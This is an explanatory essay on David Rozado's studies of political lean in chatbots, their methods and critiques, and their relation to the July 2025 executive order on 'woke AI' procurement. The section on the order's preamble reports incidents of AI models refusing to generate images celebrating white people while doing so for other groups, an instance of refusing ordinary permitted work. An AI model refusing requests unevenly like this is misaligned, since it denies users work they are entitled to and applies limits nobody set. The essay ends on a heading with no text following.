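# David Rozado's research in the 2025 US policy debate over "woke AI"

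## Rozado's measurements of political bias in chatbots, 2023 to January 2025

David Rozado is a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand who measures political bias in large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He uses "political bias" to mean a model's systematic tendency to favor one side's language, policies or politicians in what it writes. He has published some of this work through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. He was still writing for it in January 2026, when its *New Report* (2026) announced his study of how LLMs choose between people. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Judging whether Rozado's results justified or shaped that order requires knowing what he measured.

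An LLM begins as a base model, which its developer trains on a huge amount of raw web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text but is bad at following instructions, so companies rarely offer one to the public. To get a conversational model, the developer fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples are questions and good answers written by human contractors. Many developers then have people or other models grade the model's answers, and train the model toward answers that score well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all conversational models.

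### The 2023 brief and the 2024 study

In March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, the institute published Rozado's short brief *Danger in the Machine*. Rozado had put the questions from 15 political-orientation tests to ChatGPT and entered its answers into the online versions. These tests, such as the Political Compass Test, are questionnaires that place the respondent on a left-right scale. Fourteen rated ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning and one rated them as moderate. Rozado also fine-tuned a model closely related to ChatGPT on a few hundred right-leaning answers, at a computing cost of under $300. He named the resulting model RightWingGPT, and it gave right-of-center answers on tests he had kept out of its training.

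*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), published in PLOS ONE on July 31, 2024, expanded the sample from one chatbot on one date to 24 conversational models and five base models. Rozado gave each model 11 tests, ten times each. The conversational models scored left of center on most tests. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to +10, they averaged −3.69 on economics, where negative means left, and −4.19 on social questions, where negative means libertarian. Most of the same models scored as centrist on the Nolan Test, which Rozado could not explain. The base models scored near the center, about where random answers would, but on average 42% of their responses were invalid, so he called that result inconclusive.

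Rozado also repeated the steering experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning it on about 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning magazines, books and synthetic answers moved its scores left, and 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning material moved them right. A third version, trained on texts that try to integrate both perspectives, scored nearer the middle. Fine-tuning on relatively little text can therefore give a model a political lean, but Rozado said his data could not show whether fine-tuning had given ChatGPT one.

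### The 2025 report

In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado concedes that people don't normally give chatbots questionnaires with fixed answers, as his earlier tests did. His *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which the Manhattan Institute published on January 23, 2025, keeps the questionnaires and adds three measures of the longer text that models write. It covers 20 conversational models, six base models, and two models that Rozado deliberately slanted as reference points, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. He combined methods because, he argues, critics can attack any single one, while several together offset one another's weaknesses.

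Most of the data is text that Rozado had the models write. Each model wrote 810 policy recommendations, from 30 prompts on each of 27 topics, and 4,350 short texts about public figures, from 15 prompts on each of 290 people. The figures include US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and leaders of other Western countries.

#### Whose phrases does a model use?

The new element was a comparison with speeches in Congress. A 2010 study had measured the slant of news outlets this way: left-leaning ones tended to write "estate tax", as Democrats do, and right-leaning ones "death tax". Rozado took the Congressional Record for 2010–22, removed common words, and counted every two-word phrase. For each phrase he then computed a chi-square statistic:

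$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_R m_D - n_D m_R)^2}{(n_R+n_D)(m_R+m_D)(n_R+m_R)(n_D+m_D)}$$

Here $n_R$ and $n_D$ count how often Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and $m_R$ and $m_D$ count all their other phrases. The statistic is large when one party uses a phrase much more than the other. He filtered out phrases that are rare outside Congress, then kept the 1,000 most lopsided phrases for each party. By this standard, "gun violence" and "minimum wage" are Democratic phrases, and "southern border" and "religious freedom" are Republican ones.

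The next step needs a distance between a model's use of these phrases and each party's. Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two frequency distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$,

$$JSD(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. A model's score is its divergence from Democratic speech minus its divergence from Republican speech, so a negative score means that the model is closer to the Democrats.

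As an invented example, suppose only two phrases count, "gun violence" and "southern border". Democrats use them in a ratio of 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and a chatbot 60 to 40. The chatbot's divergence is then about 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Its score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09, which is on the Democratic side. A chatbot that used the two phrases equally often would score zero.

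All 20 conversational models scored on the Democratic side, and so did the base models, though by much less. LeftwingGPT scored heavily Democratic, but RightwingGPT scored only slightly Republican, even though Rozado had built it to be conservative. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be the more slanted of the two, or that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" or "marine corps". He calls the second explanation speculative. If it is right, nonpolitical prose would score mildly Democratic rather than zero.

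Rozado checked the measure by scoring a million articles published by 48 news outlets from 2017 to 2023 and comparing the scores with ratings from AllSides, an organization that sorts outlets from left to right. The correlation was r = 0.80, which is good evidence that the measure puts texts in roughly the right order. But adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the correlation, so the comparison doesn't test whether the zero point is correct.

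#### Slant, sentiment and questionnaires

Rozado had another LLM, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. He counted the labels as −1, 0 and +1 and averaged them. Every conversational model's recommendations came out predominantly left-leaning.

The same model, gpt-4o-mini, rated the texts about public figures as negative, neutral or positive toward the person. Rozado took most of the figures' political affiliations from Wikipedia and the journalists' from a Politico list. The conversational models' texts were more positive about left-of-center figures than about right-of-center ones. Base models leaned the same way in both slant and sentiment, but less strongly.

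He then gave every model three questionnaires (the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the Political Coordinates Test) ten times each. The conversational models averaged left of center on both the economic and social axes. The base models scored close to the center, although they leaned mildly left on the other measures. Rozado suspects that their answers are often too incoherent to score properly.

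#### The ranking

Rozado converted each of the four results into a z-score, $Z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, a model's distance from the group mean in standard deviations, and took the unweighted average of the four. Google's small open model Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least biased conversational model, with xAI's Grok Beta second and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 17th of 20, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash took the last two places. Even the top-ranked models had what he calls a moderate left-leaning tilt. Newer models have since superseded all twenty, so the ranking does not apply to today's chatbots.

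The ranking also doesn't seem to track the politics of the companies. Google holds both first and last place, and Gemma 1.1 7b, a larger sibling of the first-place model, is 16th. Because a z-score subtracts the group's mean, the merged figure shows a model's position relative to the others, not its distance from neutral. The finding that all of them lean left rests on the separate measures that were merged. Rozado says that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking, and that his mostly American standpoint may not carry over to other countries.

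### How well the measurements hold up

The questionnaires have drawn the most criticism. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. When the prompt listed the options but didn't require the model to choose one, four of the ten never gave a valid answer. In a sample of the invalid responses, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

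Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) on the economic and social axes when the prompt asked how it "perceives" a statement, and (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to state its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. The two models the team studied most closely mostly agreed with roughly a third of the statements in the quiz format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Most of those changes on economic questions were to the right.

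Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every rewording of the quiz. Replying to an early version of the paper, Rozado likewise argued that results lean the same way across repeats, models and tests. Scores in his 2024 study typically varied by only about 8% between repeats, even with random changes to the text around each question. He accepted that the objection to forced choice was more serious and called for tests of open-ended answers, which the 2025 report then included. His reply supports the direction of the lean but not the exact coordinates.

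Other researchers are similarly divided. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the agreement across Rozado's tests to justify using the Political Compass, while Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* uses such tests but calls them "an imperfect proxy". In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning four small models shifted their scores significantly even when the training text had no political content, and that political text made no consistent difference. Reading neutral text doesn't change a person's politics, so this finding raises doubts about what the test measures in a model.

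Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran the largest test of the questionnaire format's robustness, with 300 prompt set-ups for each of eight models in 14 languages. Most of the models leaned left-libertarian on average, but instruction wording, language and answer format all changed the scores. They also showed that when the order of the options is rotated, random guessing or always picking the first option averages out to the exact center of the chart. A near-center score can therefore reflect either moderate answers or answers with little consistent political content, which supports Rozado's caution about base models. The same ambiguity may affect the score of Gemma 1.1 2b, one of the smallest models in his ranking, though the questionnaires make up only a quarter of that score.

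A default score also doesn't necessarily describe every product built on a model, because a developer can give the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user types anything. Rozado measured what a user gets without such instructions, which is a reasonable thing to measure. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give seven leading models 12 ideological personas, ranging from moderate to hardline. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for under 3%. The team acknowledges that the persona's share is large partly because they chose personas to cover the whole ideological range.

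#### A model as judge

The slant and sentiment scores depend on gpt-4o-mini's judgment, and the report's methodological appendix describes no comparison of the model's labels with human ones. Rozado had made this comparison in 2024 for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which matched his own reading of conversational models' answers 93% of the time. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had the easier task of deciding which of a test's allowed answers each reply corresponded to.

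In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) had gpt-4o-mini sort news articles into left, center and right, a task closer to what Rozado needed, and compared its labels with AllSides' expert labels. Without extra training, the model scored about 50 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weighs the three categories equally. Its labels also exaggerated the effect of tone toward a topic on an article's perceived ideology, roughly two- to threefold compared with the experts' labels, though they got the direction of the effect right on clearly partisan topics. News articles aren't policy recommendations, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they are a reason to trust the sign of Rozado's slant scores more than their size.

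Other checks of LLM judges have had mixed results. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three LLM judges correlated with human ratings of political slant at r = 0.626, on a sample that the researchers had picked because the judges disagreed most there. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites more favorable results, including a study in which GPT-4 rated political stance and sentiment more consistently than people did. Consistency doesn't rule out bias, however, because a judge that always leans the same way is also consistent.

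Averaging four measures cancels errors when the errors are independent, but here they are only partly independent. One judge, gpt-4o-mini, produced two of the four scores, and three of the four draw on the same generated texts. If gpt-4o-mini has a political lean, it would affect the average, though it isn't clear in which direction. A left-leaning judge might rate left-leaning text as centrist, in which case Rozado's figures would understate the chatbots' lean.

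The best support in the report is probably the congressional language measure, because it doesn't use an LLM as a judge and its result agrees with the others. The direction of the bias has also held up well outside the report. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) identified a dozen papers on the question, two of them Rozado's, and none reached the opposite conclusion.

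The size of the lean is much less settled, because it depends on what the models are compared with. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), whose 2026 revision covers 43 mostly newer models, compared them with voters and members of Congress. Every model fell on the Democratic side when compared with voters in a large national survey, but most looked moderate on the main partisan axis when compared with members of Congress. Averages also hid large differences between issues, since the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and close to strong Republicans on another.

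#### Accuracy, intent and cause

None of Rozado's four measures tests whether what a model wrote is true. A model may write negatively about a politician because it leans politically or because of what the politician did, and a sentiment score doesn't distinguish between the two. Neuman and colleagues object to the word "bias" because, they argue, it conflates prejudice with ordinary differences of judgment about which principles matter most. Aldahoul and colleagues also avoid the word, because it means deviation from neutrality and political neutrality has no good definition. Rozado's use of the term is consistent enough if it means only a lean, but his data don't support the inference that a model that leans left gets things wrong.

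Rozado's measurements do not show that anyone deliberately gave the chatbots a political lean. He wrote in 2024 that his results "should not be interpreted as evidence" of this, and he repeated the caution in 2025. The contractors who write and grade answers may follow prevailing cultural norms, or guess what their employer wants, without any political plan.

Rozado leaves the cause of the lean open. The slight lean of base models hints that the training text is a source, and he cites research finding that Wikipedia, journalists and academics lean left on average. But he adds that those sources probably make up only a small part of the text. The stronger lean of conversational models suggests that fine-tuning and the grading rounds amplify it. Alternatively, those stages may be neutral, and base models may only look milder because their rambling output is hard to score.

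Later evidence favors the amplification account. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the same voter-survey questions to three base models and their conversational versions. The base models were mostly near the center, while all three conversational versions were further left, near the average strong Democrat. Three pairs is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the later training causes the shift, or why.

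## How the research was cited, and what Rozado asked of government, before the order

Between March 2023 and mid-July 2025, Rozado's studies reached the public mainly through Manhattan Institute press releases, news stories and opinion columns. No known hearing record, bill, official letter or agency filing from that period names him, but one may exist. For example, the White House's early 2025 request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal computing-research program that posted them. Any of those responses could cite his work.

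### Who used the studies, and for what claim

The Manhattan Institute linked the research to federal policy from the start. In *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), its press release for Rozado's first brief, the institute warned that the Biden administration's equity efforts could "further embed political and demographic biases" in AI systems used by agencies such as the Department of Defense. The institute reported the test results accurately and also relayed a second finding, that ChatGPT flagged negative comments as hateful when they concerned some demographic groups but not others. But the warning about federal systems was a prediction, and the tests gave it little support because Rozado had run them on the January 9, 2023 release of one public chatbot, not on anything the Defense Department used.

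Rozado also discussed the brief in a state-level outlet, Carolina Journal. The summary of the piece, *Exposing political and ideological bias in ChatGPT*, mentioned only his finding of a left-of-center bias.

In December 2023, Elon Musk responded to a chart in which Rozado had placed Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, on the political left. Musk said the chart "exaggerates the situation" but promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to *David Rozado* (2023), an unsigned blog repost. Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests had. Musk's promise does not show that xAI changed the model, or that any change was made because of the chart.

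In February 2024, Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, raised the claim that AI leans left before a House Judiciary subcommittee, without naming Rozado or citing any study. In *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff* (Lukianoff, 2024), he told members that the ideological bias of the expert class is "often found baked into existing AI". He used this to argue against regulation. He said heavy rules would leave a few companies in control of AI, and that without competing models the public could end up with "official facts" that it can't trust.

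Some press accounts of Rozado's 2024 study of 24 models were more careful than others. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* accurately reported that most of the assistants gave answers that the tests classified as left of center. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) carried a headline and summary that overstated the findings, both from an outlet that AllSides rates as leaning right. The tests scored the models' own answers to political questions, not how the models treat conservatives, so they couldn't confirm a bias against conservatives. The summary also called the study the first of its kind, although Rozado had published a smaller one the year before.

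The 2025 report came out two days after President Trump announced a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure, and the Manhattan Institute built its publicity around that news. Its *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment* (2025) called the findings "a timely reminder" to build fairness and transparency into AI. It reported the ranking accurately but left out Rozado's remark that even the best-ranked models had a moderate left-leaning tilt. It also named OpenAI as both a backer of the investment and the maker of one of the most biased models, without connecting the two.

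On January 23, the day the report appeared, Trump signed an executive order that revoked earlier AI policies and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias", as O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Given the timing, the report is very unlikely to have influenced the order's wording. Rozado's earlier studies could have influenced it, but no known document links them to the order.

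Rozado kept testing newer models that spring. Hein (2025), a newspaper columnist, described Rozado's results for five of them on four questionnaires. Grok 3 beta came closest to the center on three of the four, and the models still fell mostly on the libertarian left. Hein added that such tests are only one way to measure a model's politics.

In the weeks before the July order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft over chatbot answers about Trump's record on fighting antisemitism. This is the only official action against chatbot bias known from those weeks, and it did not originate with Rozado's research. The Missouri Attorney General's Office based the demands on its power to protect consumers from fraud and false advertising. Media Research Center (2025), a conservative watchdog group, credits two of its own reports with prompting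 the investigation. The group has an interest in taking credit, but its account at least shows that others besides Rozado were supplying evidence to officials who wanted to act.

### What Rozado wanted government to do

The recommendations that the institute listed from the 2023 brief gave government no role. They called for AI systems to stay neutral on most normative questions (questions about what ought to be done, not what is true), offer balanced sources and be open about their inner workings. They left "society" to consider whether an AI system may ever treat demographic groups differently.

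By January 2025 Rozado had a longer list of recommendations, some of which involved the state. His firmest demand concerned critical advice in fields such as health care, finance and law. He wrote that developers and operators should have fiduciary responsibilities there, which ordinarily means a duty to put the client's interests first. "Legal obligations should be enforced to prevent deception and negligent falsehoods", he wrote, and to keep the advice free from bias that could harm the people who depend on it. This is the only place in the report where he says outright that the law should control what a model writes. The demand wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a member of the public a slanted answer about gun control.

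His wording is softer on advertising. He says regulators "could" issue guidelines against misleading claims about a system's honesty and impartiality, and that companies should be able to substantiate their claims. Such a rule would cover only how a model is marketed, so a company that never advertised its chatbot as neutral would not have to show that it was.

Rozado wrote two sentences about procurement, suggesting that governments and other organizations "could also adopt procurement policies" that require AI systems to meet criteria for transparency, interpretability and bias mitigation. He expected large buyers to create demand for better products, so that developers would improve them without a general mandate. He did not say what score a model would need, who would test it or what should happen to a vendor whose model failed. Still, he had endorsed using government's buying power against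 political bias six months before the July order.

Rozado left neutrality to developers, who he said should aim for factual accuracy and keep their models from taking sides on "lawful normative issues that split the population along partisan lines". To take an invented example, a model could report the evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder, but it would set out the competing views on whether the state should execute people. The word "lawful" limits which views deserve this treatment, but Rozado doesn't explain where the limit falls, which a purchasing agency would have to know.

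Rozado also wanted more money for interpretability research, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, but he didn't say who should pay. He hoped the resulting tools could show whether particular inputs or parameters push a model toward one political side. He said users should know a model's political preferences, and suggested that providers describe their training data and feedback processes and publish a measurement of the model's biases. In the report, he didn't say whether the law should require this. Because he thought it "suboptimal" to rely on developers alone, he also called for independent organizations to monitor models continuously, with no power beyond publishing the results.

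#### The City Journal essay

Within a week of the report, Rozado addressed the new Trump administration in an essay for City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine. The January 30 newsletter from City Journal (2025) names him as the author. He asks what the administration can do about political bias in AI and answers that there is "no easy solution".

His main objection to a mandate is that requiring political neutrality is "inherently fraught", because neutrality has no universal definition and groups that disagree on core values won't agree on what a fair answer looks like. His other objections are political. Musk and two other prominent Trump supporters in technology, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, had complained about AI bias, but Republicans have traditionally opposed regulatory overreach, and strict federal oversight of AI's politics would break with that. At least half the country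 would probably distrust the effort, as would much of the world. Musk's closeness to the administration would also raise questions about a conflict of interest, since he owns a competing AI company. Rozado doesn't mention that his own ranking had just placed that company's model second-best of 20, so a rule that rewarded low bias scores might have helped Musk.

Rozado also thought that AI labs might "instinctively self-correct" without any rule if they expected the administration to dislike perceived bias. He suspected that Meta had done this when it suspended its fact-checking program on social media. He wasn't sure that such changes would be more than cosmetic.

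Rozado adds in the essay that AI would ideally be purely truth-seeking, but that complete neutrality may be unrealistic and people may have to live with slanted AI systems as they do with slanted news media. To reduce the slant, he proposes more careful selection of training data, interpretability research, disclosure rules and routine evaluation by independent, nonpartisan organizations. He does want disclosure required by law, and writes that legislation making providers reveal their training methods, data sources and known biases "could earn bipartisan support".

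The essay mentions neither procurement nor the fiduciary duties, but leaving them out of a short magazine piece doesn't mean opposing them. The essay and the report are compatible up to a point. A purchasing rule, unlike a mandate, binds only companies that want to sell to the government. Two of the report's three procurement criteria, transparency and interpretability, don't require anyone to define neutrality.

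The third criterion, bias mitigation, is harder to reconcile with the essay. An agency can't tell whether a vendor has reduced bias without some idea of what an unbiased answer would be, and Rozado says people can't agree on that. The conflict of interest also remains when the government is choosing between xAI and its competitors. The most consistent reading is probably that he favored purchasing rules about disclosure and process but was wary of the government deciding which answers are neutral, though he never put it that way in either text.

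### The case for leaving it to the market

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the White House in March 2025 that federal efforts to combat ideological bias "should be avoided" (*Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*). He was responding to Vice President JD Vance's promise that American AI would be free from such bias.

Mittelsteadt argued that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it, because models are probabilistic and too complex to test exhaustively. Government pressure to curate outputs would force developers to test, add safeguards and monitor compliance continuously, which would slow every release. OpenAI had matched Google's Deep Research tool within six weeks, and he thought this pace depended on developers being free of ideological rules. He added that customers could already choose between companies with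 different philosophies, or pick an open-source model closer to their own values. He argued that the administration should instead oppose bias that governments impose, and that its opposition might also influence states, other countries and future administrations.

Rozado and Mittelsteadt agree that perfect neutrality cannot be achieved. Mittelsteadt sees a range of models with different slants as the solution, while Rozado worries that people would pick the AI that confirms what they already believe and become more polarized.

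Mittelsteadt's evidence for the variety is weak because it consists of what companies say about their approach. For instance, he cites xAI as a company with "more conservative approaches", but Rozado had found that all 20 of the conversational models he tested, including xAI's, leaned left by default. That leaves a conservative customer with little choice. But Rozado's cheap fine-tuning experiments suggest that a company could supply a right-leaning model if enough people wanted one, which supports Mittelsteadt's case. His comment doesn't discuss procurement separately, so it is unclear whether he would object to an agency setting terms for its own purchases.

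### A survey with a different ranking

In May 2025 three political scientists, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, released a study that asked people to judge the political slant of LLM answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of 24 LLMs on 30 political topics. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

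The overall result agreed with Rozado's. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. In one example, an Alibaba model answered that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants rated it as left-leaning.

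The companies ranked very differently, however. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, xAI's the second strongest and Google's the weakest, whereas Rozado had ranked Grok Beta second-best and two Gemini models last. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where negative means toward the Democrats, and people saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

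Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Rozado tested Gemini 1.5, which Google had replaced by the time of the survey, so Google's models may have changed. He also ranked individual models, while the survey's headline results average all of each company's models. An average would hide differences as wide as those between Google's models in his ranking.

Newer versions don't obviously explain xAI's position, since Rozado's spring tests still put Grok nearest the center. The kind of text may matter more. Rozado's tests used policy recommendations, descriptions of public figures and quizzes, while the survey used direct answers to contested questions, where tone can matter a lot. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant in them. A model that answers bluntly could therefore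 look more partisan to readers than it does on a quiz, though it is a guess whether this happened to Grok.

The choice of judge could also contribute. Rozado used gpt-4o-mini to label slant and sentiment, but Grimmer told Fox Business that models "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could", which is another reason for caution about Rozado's labels. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that human judgment has a weakness too, since people may see a factually correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral.

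Other studies support Rozado's finding on Grok. Aldahoul and colleagues used voter-survey questions and found that xAI's models were the most conservative on average. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people and found that, for every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did. Those evaluators were also human, so the difference between human and machine judges can't be the whole explanation. However, the study came a year later, and approving of an answer isn't the same as finding it unslanted.

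The disagreement makes it harder to write a purchasing rule, since an agency relying on Rozado's ranking in early 2025 would have preferred xAI to Google, while one relying on the survey would have preferred Google. Hall told Harrison that the survey method gave policymakers "a way to start evaluating bias", but he noted in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's push for unbiased AI did not yet include guidance on how to define or measure bias. Grimmer thought it was "way too early" even to formulate an overarching regulation. He expected companies to use the results anyway, because customers who see less slant may be more likely to come back.

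## The executive order of July 2025 and its links to Rozado's research

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended that the government contract only with LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and the order made a similar condition binding on agencies. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), White House advisers David Sacks (Trump's AI "czar") and Sriram Krishnan designed the order. Sacks told reporters that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) was "the main one" of the ideologies they had in mind.

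### Rufo's part in the order

The Manhattan Institute has a documented link to the order through Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist and one of its senior fellows. Rufo wrote in a City Journal essay that Sacks had contacted him several weeks earlier to ask how to define "woke AI" and what principles would keep the government from buying it. Sacks credited Rufo on X, writing that for a definition of "woke", "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story. Rufo replied that he had helped "identify DEI ideologies", The American Bazaar reported.

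None of this connects the order to Rozado's studies. Neither Rufo's essay nor Sacks's post mentions him. Rufo may well have read Rozado, because City Journal had published Rozado's essay six months earlier. But Rufo's argument didn't depend on measurements. He claimed that AI companies "deliberately select the values" in their models, whereas Rozado had written in the same magazine that the bias "isn't necessarily deliberate".

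Rufo's evidence was the "constitution" that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which sets out the values it wants them to follow. He wrote that it draws on the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and on concepts from critical race theory, and that Anthropic therefore has "what many consider the most left-wing-biased AI".

Rozado's report, by contrast, ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sixth least biased of 20 models, and two older Claude models eighth and 13th.

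*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that a later benchmark by Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements. All the models scored left of center, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. The paper cautions that such tests use abstract questions rather than the tasks people give models at work. Rufo was judging the values that went into the model, while Rozado was judging its output, so both could be right. Still, a writer relying on Rozado's ranking would more likely have criticized Google or OpenAI.

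### The incidents in the preamble

The full text of the order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, uses three incidents as evidence and cites no study. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for people of other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The Action Plan's recommendation on procurement, as Axios quotes it, gives no evidence.

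The preamble names no companies, but the first incident it describes involved Google. In early 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced images of Black and Asian Founding Fathers. Google apologized and explained that Gemini had overcorrected for diversity, even in "cases that should clearly not show a range", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and Trump adviser, called the results "100% intentional". The preamble is closer to Andreessen's view, since it blames training that put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google evidently wanted diverse images in general, but that doesn't show that it intended to misrepresent historical groups such as Vikings.

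The Gemini image incident is also weak evidence about the politics of a chatbot's written answers, which Rozado measured. In January, City Journal's newsletter introduced his essay by recalling the images. But they had been notorious for almost a year by then, and nobody drafting an order would have needed Rozado to learn of them.

The order may not cover the kind of system in its best-known example. Its requirements apply to LLMs, which it defines as models that generate natural-language responses. Agencies decide whether to apply the same principles to other kinds of AI, using factors that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supplies. Gemini, the system in the example, is a chatbot that also makes images, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the order covers it.

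### What the order requires

The order applies only to what the government buys. According to its preamble, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. Agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory.

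The second is ideological neutrality. LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user. A model may therefore write a progressive speech for a user who asks for one, and a developer may build in a judgment if users can easily find out about it.

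The order gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, 2025, to tell agencies how to apply the principles. OMB missed the deadline by three weeks. The guidance had to allow for technical limitations and avoid being too prescriptive. It also had to let vendors satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies were to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights, the numbers a developer sets through training and usually keeps secret.

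Every LLM contract signed after the guidance is issued must require compliance. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

OMB also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. These exceptions could matter a great deal, because they might cover some of the Defense Department work that news stories cited when discussing the order's financial leverage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a contract for that work worth up to $200 million.

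### A lean that nobody intended

Suppose a developer hires contractors to grade its model's answers and tells them nothing about politics, and the finished chatbot leans left on all four of Rozado's measures. The order's ban on encoding political judgments would not apply to this developer, because it covers only what developers do intentionally.

The requirement to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool is harder to dismiss because it doesn't mention intent. An agency that read those words alone could reject the model because of its scores. But the same sentence also prohibits manipulating responses, and manipulation usually implies a purpose. The truth-seeking principle doesn't resolve whether the model complies, since Rozado's measures don't test accuracy. On the most natural reading it does comply, though an agency that wanted to reject it could cite some of the order's text.

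The case is less clear if the developer has seen the scores and leaves the lean in place. An agency could then argue that the lean has become intentional, and the order does not settle whether that argument is valid.

A developer that secretly told its graders to prefer progressive policies would violate the ban, even if the resulting slant were slight. If it published the instructions where users could easily find them, it could claim the exception for accessible judgments, however strong the slant, but it would still have to argue that its model was a "neutral" tool.

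An agency can't tell from a bias score alone whether a vendor has violated the order's ban. It also needs to know what the developer did, which Rozado's studies don't show. Michigan Public reported that AI scholars saw no proof that anyone had intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers. Even Elon Musk, who wants an "anti-woke" chatbot, has blamed the bias on the amount of "woke content on the internet", an explanation based on training data rather than intent.

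### How close is the order to Rozado's recommendations?

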